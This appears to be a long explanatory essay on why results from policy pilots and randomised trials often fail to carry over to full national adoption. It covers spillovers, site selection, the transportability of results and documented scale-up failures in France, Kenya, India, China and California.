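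Suppose a scheme coaches people who apply to train as nurses. There are places for half the applicants, and a place is worth 40 to whoever gets it. Coaching costs 2. When hardly anyone else has it, it raises an applicant's chance of a place from 50% to 75%, which is worth 10, so each member of a small trial gains 8 on average. But the number of places is fixed, so coached applicants gain theirs at the expense of uncoached ones. When everyone is coached, each applicant's chance is back at 50%, and each is 2 worse off than if nobody had been coached.

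If the effects change in proportion to coverage, the gains and losses compared with a world without either scheme are as follows.

| Coverage | Care credits: member | Coaching: member | Coaching: non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | −2 | 8 | 0 |
| 5% | −1.5 | 7.5 | −0.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 6 | −2 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | −5 |
| Near 100% | 8 | −2 | −10 |

Comparing members of the coaching scheme with non-members hides the harm it does. Members do better by exactly 8 at every level of coverage, because both groups lose at the same rate as coverage grows. A government could extend the scheme step by step, make this comparison each time, and find the same excellent result until it had made everyone poorer. Individual applicants could not escape by refusing coaching, since the last person without it would lose 10 and so has a strong reason to buy it. Incremental planning avoids this outcome only if the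 planners also compare non-members with people in places where the scheme does not exist.

The care credits raise the opposite difficulty, because their designer can predict that a small trial will fail and still claim that full adoption will succeed, much as Marx and Engels explained away the failure of utopian colonies. But trials at two levels of coverage can test the designer's formula, which predicts that members will lose 1.5 at 5% coverage and only 1 at 10%. If both trials show the same loss, the promised gain at full coverage is in doubt.

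Researchers already vary coverage on purpose. In *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, a trial in Honduras, they randomly chose what share of households in each village would receive the help, then randomly chose the households. This let them estimate the effect on both the households that received the help and the untreated households in the same villages. Predicting the effect of full coverage from the coverage levels in a trial still requires an assumption. Extending a straight line from 5% and 10% to 100% is a long extrapolation, and the care credits might, for instance, become harder to police as the membership grows.

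### What a closed community can and cannot capture

A trial can cover a tiny share of the country but most of the people a participant meets. The benefit of the care scheme depends on coverage among the people a member deals with. If all the members live in one town and do 90% of their dealings with one another, each gains 10 × 0.9 − 2 = 7, even though national coverage is close to zero. A closed community can therefore capture the spillovers within it, such as trust between neighbours or the habit of looking after one another's children.

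*Partial interference*, a term from vaccine research that *Designs for Vaccine Studies* explains, means that people affect others in their own group but not people in other groups. Where this holds, researchers can measure the global effect by treating some whole groups and leaving others alone. In an example from *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (2024), researchers randomise sub-districts of India instead of single villages. If effects spill over between villages but stay inside each sub-district, comparing treated and untreated sub-districts gives the full effect of treating everyone. The comparison also works if effects reach up to 20 kilometres, provided the researchers use only a suitable subset of the villages.

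Markets seldom respect such boundaries. Faridani and Niehaus mention a reform of public works in India that changed wages, land rents and the number of firms beyond the sub-districts where it took place. They assume instead that spillovers weaken with distance but never quite stop, and then work out how fast an estimate can approach the truth. With n units spread over d dimensions, and spillovers that fade with the power γ of distance, the error of the best method they consider shrinks in the worst case in proportion to

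n^(−1/(2 + d/γ)).

On a map, d is 2. If spillovers fade with the square of distance, γ is also 2 and the error shrinks with the cube root of n. Halving the error then takes eight times as many units, rather than the four times needed in an ordinary trial without spillovers. Faridani and Niehaus recommend treating large clusters of neighbouring units together where possible, so that some people have almost all their neighbours treated and others have almost none treated.

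Even this does not help with effects that are equally strong at any distance. If half the towns in the country adopted the 25-hour week, the other half would pay more for nurses too, so the price rise would cancel out in a comparison between them.

Migration can also distort a trial's results. If surgeons who want long hours leave the town, its hospital suffers more than it would under global adoption, when they would have nowhere else to go. If people move in for the income floor, the fund may run short because of an influx that would not occur if every town had an income floor. The council could close the town's borders, but a closed town would be a poor model of a country because it could not train its own surgeons under any arrangement.

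### Carrying a result to another place

Even if spillovers are small, the panel has to ask whether the result would hold in towns with different people. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, computer scientists who study causal reasoning, complain that discussions of external validity mostly list what might go wrong. Researchers, they write, "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". *External Validity* (2014) sets out to state those assumptions. It calls a result *transportable* if researchers can work out the effect in a new population from the original experiment and ordinary observations of that population.

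Their simplest example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result people want to apply in New York, where the population is older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, researchers can take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by the size of that group in New York:

effect in New York = Σ (effect at age z in Los Angeles) × (share of people aged z in New York).

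The panel could likewise reweight the town's results to match the country's age mix. If the scheme raised satisfaction by 6 points among residents under 40 and by 1 point among older ones, the average gain in a town where half the residents are under 40 is 3.5 points. In a country where 30% of people are under 40, the average gain would be 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5 points.

This works for age because age itself affects how people respond. Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that nobody recorded age, and that the researchers know only how well people speak the language, which is correlated with age but doesn't affect the outcome. The two cities differ in language skill. This may be because New Yorkers are older, in which case the result needs adjusting. Or New Yorkers may be the same age as people in Los Angeles but have learned the language earlier, in which case the original result holds and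 adjusting it would introduce an error. The data fit both explanations, so the researchers need to know why the cities differ before they can decide whether to adjust.

Pearl and Bareinboim record such knowledge in *selection diagrams*, where arrows run from causes to effects and a square marks each point where the two populations might differ. A missing square is an assumption that the process works the same way in both places. If the populations differ only in how readily people take up a treatment, the result of a randomised trial carries over unchanged, because the treatment was assigned at random. If they differ in a measured trait such as age, researchers can reweight the trial's results to match the new population. If they differ in something through which the treatment affects the outcome, as when the scheme cuts working hours and shorter hours make people happier, the reweighting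 has to use the hours that people in the new place would work under the scheme. Estimating those hours may require a further assumption. If the populations differ in how the outcome itself comes about, reweighting will not help, and researchers must estimate the effect in the new place.

Differences in age and occupation between the town's residents and the rest of the country are easy to adjust for. It is harder to account for whether a nurse in the capital would respond to shorter hours as a nurse of the same age does in a small town where everyone knows her, because no census records that. The change in coverage, from one town to the whole country, is harder still to account for. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula reweights effects that have already been observed, and a trial in one town can't show how a nurse would respond in a country where every nurse works 25 hours.

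### A nearby improvement or a distant ideal

The philosopher Gerald Gaus considers the choice between Popper's caution and Elster's ambition in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictures all possible societies as points on a landscape, where similar societies lie close together and more just ones stand higher. If the landscape were one smooth hill, nobody would need to know what the ideal society looks like, because every local improvement would lead towards it. If it has many peaks, the nearest may lie in a different direction from the highest, and people who want to reach the highest may first have to go downhill, through less just societies. Gaus expects many peaks because institutions affect how well other institutions work, as competition and the pollution tax did in the factory example.

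But he also thinks people know their own neighbourhood of the landscape far better than distant parts. They have lived in societies like their own, and their predictions become less reliable the further a proposal departs from them. So reformers must sometimes choose between a fairly certain improvement nearby and a distant ideal they understand poorly. Gaus warns that those who always choose the ideal will keep giving up real gains in justice for something that may turn out not to exist. He prefers an open society in which people with different views of justice explore different parts of the landscape and learn from one another.

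Gaus's warning has less force when people understand what will happen on the way to full adoption. With the care credits, the country would know that members lose at most 2 each and break even at 20% coverage. Accepting those early losses could be sensible, and trials at rising coverage would show early on whether the formula was wrong. With the town's scheme, the AI system may have a forecast for full coverage, but that is where the panel has the least experience to check it against. If the town does badly and the system replies that the benefits will come when everyone joins, the panel should ask it what ought to happen at 1% and 5%, and get the answer in writing before the next towns begin.

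## Selected volunteers, chosen sites and extra effort

Researchers need to know how a trial town differs from the rest of the country before they apply its result nationally, and trials tend to differ in fairly predictable ways. People who expect to like an arrangement volunteer for it. Organisers choose places where they think it will go well, and officials who know that the national government is watching put in extra effort and money. The invented town may have all these problems, since its council asked for the scheme and its mayor may hope to be remembered for it.

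### People who join and people who leave

Even a mild form of volunteering changes who is in a trial. Households have to apply for an insulation rebate, so the applicants are mostly people who were already thinking about their energy bills. *Limitations of Econometric Evaluation of Nonrandomized Residential Energy Efficiency Programs* describes some selection as unavoidable in any programme that people must opt into. A lottery among the applicants would show how the rebate affects them, but not how it would affect households that didn't apply.

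In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) gathered records of 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States and counted what each required of its members, such as giving up alcohol, meat or private property. The religious communes lasted much longer than the secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more also tended to last longer, but extra demands made no clear difference among secular communes.

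Hard rules may work as a filter. The evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, in *My Spiritual Journey Part 5*, gives the example of a painful initiation, which nobody would go through without meaning to stay. But if filtering were the whole explanation, hard rules should have helped the secular communes too. Perhaps shared ritual also makes people more cooperative. Ruffle and Sosis (2007) ran field experiments in religious and secular kibbutzim, Israel's collective settlements. Religious men cooperated more than religious women or secular members of either sex, and the men who joined most often in collective ritual cooperated most. Ruffle and Sosis allow that cooperative men may instead go to prayers more often. The difference matters to anyone hoping to copy a commune, because rules that work by filtering would not help a country, which cannot turn its citizens away.

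Kibbutzim traditionally shared income equally whatever work a member did, which favours people who would earn less elsewhere. The economist Ran Abramitzky, who traced members through Israeli census records, found that people with lower earnings were more likely to join and that more educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. Kibbutzim guarded against this by vetting applicants and by owning everything in common, so that members who left took almost nothing with them. After a debt crisis in the 1980s, many gave up equal pay. The richer ones were more likely to keep it, presumably because their members had more to lose by leaving.

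A community's survival is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose 100 people join a commune and rate life there from 0 to 10. Forty rate it at 8 and 60 rate it at 3, so the average is 5. If 45 of the unhappy members then leave, the average among the remaining 55 rises to 6.6, although nobody's life in the commune has improved. If the most skilled members are the most likely to leave, as in the kibbutzim, the commune's financial accounts may instead make it look worse than it is.

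Researchers can correct part of this with *intention-to-treat* analysis, which keeps everyone who started in the final average, even those who have left. This measures the effect of entering an arrangement that people can leave. Under global adoption they could not leave, and the analysis cannot show how the 45 would have felt if they had had to stay. Volunteering is less of a problem with children who grow up in a community, since they never chose to join.

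Long survival shows that an arrangement can keep enough people willing to live under it. *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes* (Coşgel, 2021) reports that the Shakers, a celibate American sect that held its property in common, were as productive as nearby family farms. This answers the objection that nobody works hard without private gain, at least for people who chose to be Shakers. Eastern and western Shakers also farmed more like their neighbours than like each other, so a visitor to a single Shaker village might have learned more about local farming than about communal property.

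### How the choice of place misled energy researchers

The choice of places can distort a trial's results even when hardly any individual volunteers. Opower, an American company, sends households letters that compare their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. Utilities pay for the letters, and a lottery assigns customers to receive them or to join a control group. Customers keep getting the letters unless they call to cancel, and only about 0.6% cancel in the first year. Allcott (2015) assembled 111 of these randomised trials in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities. The letters were nearly the same everywhere, so differences in the results came mainly from the places and their customers.

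Allcott used the first ten sites, with data on 508,000 households, to forecast the average saving at the next 101. The forecasts were too high, although ten successful replications spread across a country would persuade most governments. The later sites saved 1.26% of their electricity, and two standard methods of adjusting for differences between households overestimated the saving by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points. For a nationwide programme, the error would be worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year.

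The larger error came from raising the forecast because homes with electric heating, which save more, made up 12% of the early sample but 36% of the later sites. This adjustment seemed sensible, but it could not account for differences between utilities. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up early, and their customers responded more strongly. Investor-owned utilities mostly waited for proof that the letters worked, and then saw smaller savings, perhaps because their customers took less notice of them. Within each utility, managers often began with the heaviest users, who had the most to cut. Even so, the utility traits that Allcott could measure explained just under a third of the decline in savings from earlier to later sites.

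Much of this selection was unintentional. According to Opower's co-founder, neither the company nor its first partners had much idea where the letters would work best. Medical researchers have selected more deliberately. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck. Both accepted only experienced surgeons with low death rates among their patients. The trials went well, and use of the operation nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part, and drugs might have been better for some of their patients.

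### Which places China chooses for its policy experiments

Government pilots also involve career and political motives. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025, *Journal of Political Economy*) examines how the Chinese government has tried out policies since 1980 before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. For the working-paper version, Wang and Yang (2021) collected 19,812 official documents that mention "experimentation points" or "experimental zones" and sorted them into 633 experiments begun by 98 central ministries and commissions. The subjects range from carbon trading to insurance against farming disasters. The average experiment lasted a little over two years, and slightly more than half of the completed ones became national policy.

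China's National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates national policy, says that trial sites should be fairly representative. For each experiment, Wang and Yang compared economic output per person in participating and non-participating places in the year before it began. If a province had passed the experiment on to some of its cities or counties, they compared those only with others in the same province. The trial sites were richer on average in 80.7% of the experiments, whereas random selection would produce about half. The gap was statistically significant in 50.5% of the experiments, at a threshold that random selection would reach in about 10%.

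The government's preference for rich places was stronger when it had set no timetable for national adoption, which is when it had most to learn. This makes it less likely that the government had a good reason to start there, such as wanting a smooth launch for a policy it had already decided to adopt. Wang and Yang also simulated the trials a government would design if it cared only about its own expected benefit and not about learning. The simulated trials favoured rich places far less than the real ones did.

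Wang and Yang found better explanations in politics. Local leaders who took part in a successful experiment had a 22.3% higher chance of promotion, while a failed one brought no such increase. Ambitious leaders therefore had reason to volunteer their cities. Wang and Yang estimated each city leader's chance of promotion from age, rank and time in office, and compared the same city in different years so that lasting differences between cities could not drive the result. A city joined more experiments in years when its leader's estimated chance of promotion was higher.

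Wang and Yang used changes of minister to study favouritism. When a new minister had previously worked full-time in a province, the ministry's experiments there rose by 28.8%. Provinces cannot choose ministers, so the new connection is the most likely cause. The government also tended not to choose cities with recent protests. Wang and Yang calculate that misaligned incentives between levels of government, such as career ambition and patronage, account for nearly half of the preference for rich places.

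### Extra spending while the capital was watching

Local leaders could also improve their results after a trial had begun, most simply by spending more. Wang and Yang divided county budgets into six categories, matched each experiment to one of them, and applied a method called *triple differences*. Imagine that a county tries out a farming policy, and that its farm spending rises by 12% while its other spending rises by 4%. In counties outside the trial, farm spending grows by 3 percentage points more than other spending. The increase that goes with the trial is then

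(12 − 4) − 3 = 5 percentage points.

The first subtraction removes whatever raised the county's whole budget, and the second removes whatever raised farm spending everywhere.

The real increase in spending was also about 5% for each additional experiment, and it was larger when the local leader had better prospects of promotion. Wang and Yang found no such rise in the counties that joined when the policies went national, which suggests that the increase did not simply reflect higher running costs.

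Leaders with more to gain also wrote local plans that differed more from those of places in earlier rounds, according to a computer comparison of the texts. Some of these differences may have been improvements, but the leaders had a reason to make their plans stand out whether or not the differences made them better.

### Whether the government allowed for the distortions

A government that understood all this could discount the results of its trials. To find out whether China's did, Wang and Yang looked for events that would improve a site's results without improving the policy itself. They first looked at land revenue. Chinese counties earn money when they convert farmland for building, and the amount depends on how much suitable land they have and on national interest rates. Neither factor has much to do with whether a health policy, for example, works. Wang and Yang isolated the part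 of land revenue that the two factors together predict, a method known as *instrumental variables*. A windfall of this kind that doubled a trial county's land revenue in a given year made the policy 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

They also studied trials in which the city's leader changed partway through. When the new leader had one standard deviation more to gain from promotion than the old one, the policy's chance of national adoption rose by 7.1 percentage points. Changes of leader before the trial had no similar effect.

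Wang and Yang conclude that the government credited policies with some results that came from local money and effort. Rich counties or ambitious leaders might also have lobbied harder for a policy, in which case the government may not have been mistaken. Either way, luck and ambition at the trial sites affected which policies the rest of the country received.

The policies' effect on economic growth was 74% smaller in the places that joined at national adoption than in the trial sites. Wang and Yang could not cleanly separate how much of this drop came from the choice of sites and how much from extra effort, because rich places also tended to have ambitious leaders. Some of the drop may come from the rise in coverage itself. Among the places that joined late, those most like the trial sites benefited most, so regularly testing in rich places may have led the country to adopt policies that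 suit rich places.

One long experiment shows how much can be learned by including poorer sites. Between 2003 and 2013, the government let more than 1,100 counties deal with their province directly on budgets instead of going through the city above them. The counties that joined in the first two years were much richer than average, and richer counties grew faster under the reform. If the government had stopped collecting evidence then, it would have had good reason to think the reform a success. Later rounds brought in poorer counties, where growth suffered. Wang and Yang project that across the whole country the gains and losses would have roughly cancelled out. The government ended the experiment in 2015 and did not extend it nationwide.

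### Remedies and what they leave uncorrected

Allcott tested random site selection by treating the 111 Opower sites as a complete population and trying to predict their average saving from a subset. A modest number of randomly drawn sites gave a noticeably better forecast than the same number taken in the order they had joined. Forecasts based on joining order did not match the random ones until all but the last 10 to 30 sites were included.

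Sites can refuse to take part, however. The organisers of an American job-training study in the 1980s at first hoped to choose sites at random, but only 16 of the 200 they approached agreed. Central governments can order places to take part, and in China the sites that ministries assigned were closer to representative than those that could opt in. But the assigned sites were still richer than average, perhaps because the officials choosing them had favourites. Choosing sites by a compulsory lottery would prevent both refusals and favouritism, but not extra effort once the trial began.

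With only a few sites, a lottery can also draw an unrepresentative set by chance. In *Where to Experiment?*, Bouyamourn (2025) proposes choosing sites whose combined mix of measured traits matches the population's as closely as possible. He measures closeness by the *Wasserstein distance*, roughly the smallest total change in people's traits that would turn one mix into the other, and derives upper limits on the forecast's error. The method cannot match sites on traits that nobody has measured.

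Reweighting a finished trial has the same weakness. It was the better of the two methods Allcott tried, but its forecast was still about a third too high. It also requires the trial to include some people of every relevant kind. If all the self-employed left the town before the scheme began, no weighting of the remaining residents would show how the self-employed would fare.

Researchers who do not trust an adjustment can report bounds, meaning the lowest and highest effects that fit the evidence. Suppose that 30% of the country's adults would volunteer for the scheme, and that volunteers in a trial gain 5 points of satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100. Nobody knows the effect on the other 70%. If the panel assumes only that it lies somewhere between a loss of 20 points and a gain of 20, and leaves aside the effects of coverage, the national average lies between

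0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 20 = −12.5 and 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 15.5.

If the panel also assumes that people who would refuse gain no more than volunteers do, the upper limit falls to 5. The lower limit stays at −12.5, and raising it would require a stronger assumption or evidence from people who did not want to join. Bounds like these avoid overstating the evidence, but a council that has waited three years for an answer may not find them very useful.

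Allcott therefore suggests making an extra effort to recruit reluctant partners. This can help even if some still refuse, because researchers can compare places that volunteered at once with places that needed a lot of persuading. If the benefits shrink as reluctance grows, they are probably smaller still among those who refused. Persuasion may change the trial, though. If a town joins for a large grant, its residents may be judging the grant as well as the scheme.

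The economist Ahlin models places that decide for themselves whether to join a trial of a risky policy. He concludes that places that stay out may learn no more from the trial, even if it is randomised and repeated many times, than from an observational study. In the Opower programme, however, randomised trials at other sites predicted a site's savings better than non-experimental estimates from the site itself. But a letter about electricity is cheap and nearly harmless, while a new system of work and income is a much bigger risk, and the towns that expect to suffer most from it would probably not join.

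The remedy for extra effort is to run the trial with a budget and staff that the country could afford everywhere. The town's panel could fix the budget in advance and publish what the council spends, including officials' overtime. If the company behind the AI system sends engineers to adjust the software every night, the panel should count their hours too, because the country would need 2,000 such teams, one for each area of the town's size. Even with ordinary resources, residents would still know that the whole country is watching, and a designer could still tune the scheme to pass the trial.

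Wang and Yang point out that China's rewards for local leaders whose experiments succeed also make leaders willing to try new policies, so ending the rewards could discourage experiments. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) finds that a turn towards central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation of policies, often at an economic cost. It may be better to keep the rewards but give them for accurate results, including well-documented failures. A mayor who expected promotion for showing that the scheme did not work would have less reason to hide its faults.

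## What happened when successful pilots were enlarged

A policy can work differently once it spreads, even if the government piloted it in typical places on an ordinary budget. Participants may have gained in ways that left their neighbours worse off. The larger programme may need more skilled staff than exist, or a ministry may take over from the charity that ran the pilot. Sometimes the effect was never as large as the published trials suggested. Economists have documented all of these problems, as well as two programmes that did far more good than a study of their participants alone would have found.

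### Job-search help in France and Sweden

The Honduran health trial used a *saturation design*. Researchers randomly chose what share of households to treat in each village, then randomly chose the households. If a programme affects only its participants, untreated people should do equally well whatever share of their neighbours is treated.

In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues used this design to test whether job-search help creates jobs or only helps its clients get jobs that other people would have taken. The French government paid private agencies to help people under 30 who had at least two years of higher education and had been out of work for about six months or more. Each client was supposed to meet a personal caseworker every week. An agency earned its full fee only if the client found a job with a contract of at least six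 months and was still employed six months later. The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, a lottery determined which market would have 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its eligible job seekers assigned to the programme.

Eight months after being offered help, unemployed graduates were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than other graduates in the same areas. But those other graduates were 2.1 points less likely to have one than graduates in areas without the programme. Most of the 2.5-point gap therefore came from losses in the comparison group. The offer raised a graduate's chances by about 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

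Only 43% of the unemployed graduates who received an offer took it up, so Crépon and colleagues also estimated the programme's effect on participants. For every 1,000 participants, 57 more found stable jobs than would be expected from untreated graduates in the same areas, and 36 more than would be expected from graduates in areas without the programme. There were also about 2,300 untreated graduates nearby for every 1,000 participants, and an estimated 48 of them missed out on jobs. This implies a net loss of 12 jobs, although the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the programme created or destroyed jobs overall. By twelve months the participants' advantage had disappeared.

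These results fit a labour market in which employers create few extra jobs when people search harder. As expected in such a market, displacement was worst where jobs were scarce. In depressed areas after the 2008 recession began, participants gained 14.5 points and untreated graduates lost 7.7. Elsewhere, the researchers found no significant displacement.

The evidence has gaps, however. The loss to untreated graduates was significant only at the 10% level, and it appeared among men but not women, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain. The loss also did not clearly grow with the share of eligible graduates treated. One reason may be that eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so moving from a 25% area to a 75% area raised the treated share of young job seekers by less than 10 points. Even in the 100% areas, the programme did not cover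 everyone competing for the jobs. Graduates there did 2 points better than graduates in areas without the programme, but the difference could be due to chance. The study had no data on whether less educated job seekers lost out.

Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2019), in *Does Job Search Assistance Reduce Unemployment?*, ran a similar experiment at 72 Swedish employment offices in 2015. Half the offices offered extra meetings with a caseworker, generally to a random half of their newly unemployed clients. The rate at which people left unemployment rose by 4.6% among those who received the help and fell by 3.8% among the other clients of the same offices. The help worked mainly because caseworkers pointed people to suitable vacancies early, and other people missed out on those jobs. Caseworkers had not neglected the other clients to make time for the meetings.

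The Swedish programme still had a small positive effect overall. In a model fitted to the results, extending it to every newly unemployed person lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points. Whether this made people better off overall depended on how quickly employers responded by advertising more jobs. In the version published in 2025, Cheung and colleagues likewise say that the answer depends on where the displacement occurs and how firms react. Six months of trials could not settle this, because firms may take longer than that to notice that hiring has become easier.

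### Cash in rural Kenya

Spillovers can also be good. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, studied the effects of payments of about $1,000 each from the charity GiveDirectly to more than 10,500 poor households in western Kenya. The 653 villages in the study belonged to groups, and a lottery decided whether two thirds or one third of the villages in each group would receive the money. Households qualified if they had a thatched roof, and every qualifying household in the chosen villages was paid. In the twelve months when the most money was paid out, the payments equaled about 16% of the yearly output of the villages that received them.

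About eighteen months after the payments began, recipients were spending $339 a year more, after adjustment for local prices. Households that had received nothing were spending $335, or 13%, more. These households were earning more, mostly in wages, and had not borrowed, run down their savings or received much from their neighbours. Local businesses' revenue had risen by 65% in the villages that received money and by 48% in those that did not, so comparing the two kinds of village would have missed most of the effect on businesses. About five households had received no transfer for each one that had, so most of the extra spending at that point came from people GiveDirectly had never paid.

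The researchers summarise the wider effect as a *multiplier*, the increase in local output for each dollar transferred. They estimate that a household spends about 76 cents of each extra dollar on goods and services produced locally. Whoever receives those 76 cents spends 76% of them locally in turn, and so on, which gives

0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2.

Measuring the changes in spending and income directly gives a lower multiplier of about 2.5. Its standard error is 1.4, so the data do not rule out a value below 1.

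Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, even though so much money arrived. Egger and colleagues suggest that many businesses had spare time. The typical shop or workshop had one worker and fewer than two customers an hour, and a miller waiting for someone to bring grain can serve more people without hiring anyone. They call this speculative, but it would help explain why output grew without much new investment.

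The money in this experiment came from foreign donors and amounted to less than 0.1% of Kenya's national output. If the government funded a national programme through taxes, taxpayers would have less to spend, and if every region received transfers, spare capacity might run out and prices might rise. The experiment is good evidence that outside money helps a poor district as a whole, but much weaker evidence about a country that pays for its own transfers. Paul Niehaus, one of the researchers, co-founded GiveDirectly, as the article discloses.

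### Better-run public works in India

India guarantees rural households a certain amount of paid work each year on public projects, but workers have often been paid late or not in full. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023), in *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*, examined a technological reform that improved how the scheme ran. A lottery decided the order in which 157 sub-districts of about 60,000 people each received it. Participating households' earnings rose by 14% and poverty fell by 26%, although the government spent no more on the scheme. Only 14% of the income gains came from the public works, and the rest came from other earnings, as private employers hired more people and paid them better.

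In an earlier version of their paper, Muralidharan and colleagues explain the rise in private employment, despite higher wages, by employers' power to set wages. Suppose a landowner employs ten workers at 100 rupees a day and would have to offer everyone 105 to attract an eleventh. The eleventh worker would cost 105 rupees plus a 5-rupee raise for each of the other ten, or 155 in all. If the extra work is worth 130 rupees, the landowner does not hire. Once well-run public works give people a better alternative, nobody in the village will work for less than 105. The landowner now has to pay the ten workers 105 anyway, so hiring an eleventh adds only 105 rupees to the wage bill, less than the 130 the work is worth.

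Businesses outside farming also grew in number and employed more people despite the higher wages, perhaps because better-paid workers had more to spend locally, which is the explanation Muralidharan and colleagues favour.

A lottery among the households of each village would have missed most of these benefits, because private wages would have risen for the control group too. The reform would have looked like a modest administrative success. The trial in the invented town might also understate the benefits, because a limit of 25 paid hours could force nearby employers to improve their offers, and residents of the comparison town would then gain too.

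### When a different organisation takes over

Expanding a school programme in Kenya meant changing who ran it. Earlier trials had found that pupils learned more when schools hired an extra teacher on a short contract, which gave the teacher a reason to perform well. As the government prepared to hire such teachers nationwide, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, arranged a comparison within the reform, in which an international charity managed the new teachers in some schools and the government managed them in others. The comparison covered 192 government primary schools in 2010 and 2011, according to *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials.

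The teachers' contracts were identical, but test scores rose significantly only where the charity was in charge. The government's teachers had no effect. Measured differences between the two groups of teachers explained little of this gap. In an earlier version of their paper, Bold and colleagues trace it to weak administration and to political forces that the expansion set off. The teachers' union had opposed the short contracts, and the government eventually promised the contract teachers permanent posts. A teacher who expects a permanent post has much less reason to worry about renewal, even if the contract's wording stays the same.

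A travel subsidy in Bangladesh had a related problem. In the north of the country, farm work is scarce before the autumn rice harvest and poor families eat less. In *Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology* (2014), Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak offered randomly chosen households $8.50, about the price of a bus ticket, to send someone elsewhere for work. The offer led 22% of households to send a migrant. Those households ate better, and some kept sending migrants in later years without the money. A later experiment varied the share of poor households offered the money in each village. Farm wages rose for people who stayed behind, so the effects on non-migrants also looked encouraging.

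The charity Evidence Action then expanded the idea into a large loan programme. A randomised evaluation of the 2017 season found that it had not increased migration, and the charity closed it in 2019. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, by Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, attributes the failure to the choice of borrowers. Local staff had to find people to take the loans, and the easiest to persuade were those who already planned to travel. The programme could therefore meet its lending targets and look successful to managers while changing hardly anybody's plans.

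### Smaller classes and the supply of teachers

An expanded programme can also run short of the people it needs, even if the same kind of organisation runs it. From 1985, Tennessee randomly assigned children from kindergarten to third grade in about 80 schools to classes of 13 to 17 pupils or of 22 to 25. Those in the smaller classes did better in reading and mathematics. Partly because of these results, California offered its schools extra money in 1996 for classes of no more than 20 in the same grades, where the average had been close to 30. Schools across the state had to compete for thousands more teachers. Within a few years, the share of teachers in these grades without full certification rose from about 2% to more than 12%.

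Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, found that smaller classes still helped if the teachers were equally good. But the rush to hire teachers lowered the quality of teaching in some schools, particularly those where most pupils were black, and this offset some or all of the benefit.

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that a smaller class raises a pupil's score by 4 points and an unprepared teacher lowers it by 10. If a trial needs only a few dozen extra teachers, its organizers can find good ones, and scores rise by 4 points. If expansion puts unprepared teachers in 30% of classes, the average gain falls to 4 − (0.3 × 10) = 1 point. In a poor district where half the classes get such a teacher, the average score falls by 1 point, even though the Tennessee result was correct.

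California also introduced the policy almost everywhere at once, which left few schools with large classes for comparison and made its effects hard to measure. A slower expansion would have given the state better evidence and teacher-training colleges time to produce more teachers.

### Nudges in journals and in government

A *nudge* is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a clearer letter or a reminder to enrol in a pension. Several governments have set up nudge units to design and test such changes. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) collected every trial run by two of the largest units in the United States, 126 in all, covering 23 million people. Nudges in these trials raised the share of people who did what was encouraged by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals.

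DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges themselves, because the units worked on different topics and used different methods. The gap therefore doesn't show that nudges lose most of their power when governments use them on a large scale.

Small samples make selective publication worse because only exaggerated results stand out from the noise. Suppose a nudge really raises enrolment by 2 points, and each small trial measures this with a standard error of 2 points. An estimate is statistically significant only if it exceeds about 3.9. Roughly one trial in six will reach that level by luck, and the estimates from those trials will average about 5. If journals publish only the significant results, readers will believe the nudge is two and a half times as effective as it is. A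 government that then introduces it nationally will find an effect of 2 points and may blame its staff for the shortfall.

Before publishing their results, the researchers asked people to predict how well the government nudges would work. Most forecasters overestimated the effects, but people who worked on nudges professionally were almost exactly right (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020, working paper). The professionals had presumably seen many trials that were never published in a journal. An AI system that learned about policy mainly from published studies could also overestimate effects, so the town's panel should ask what evidence supports the forecast of halved unemployment.

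### What a better pilot could have revealed

The economist John List calls a fall in benefits at larger scale a "voltage drop". In *The Voltage Effect* (2022), he tells organisers to check for five causes: a false positive in the original trial, unrepresentative participants, conditions that cannot be reproduced elsewhere, spillovers, and costs that rise as the programme grows. He illustrates the third with restaurants. One that succeeds because of its ingredients is easier to expand into a chain than one that succeeds because of its chef, who cannot be copied. Results can depend just as much on which organisation runs a programme, as they did with Kenya's contract teachers.

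False positives are the easiest of these to reduce, because repeating a trial helps so much. Suppose that 10% of the ideas people test really work, that a trial detects a working idea 80% of the time, and that it wrongly approves a useless one 5% of the time. The chance that an approved idea really works is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%.

If a second independent trial also succeeds, the chance rises to about 97%. Repeating the trial would not have revealed California's shortage of good teachers, though, because the schools in each of ten more trials like Tennessee's could have found enough of them.

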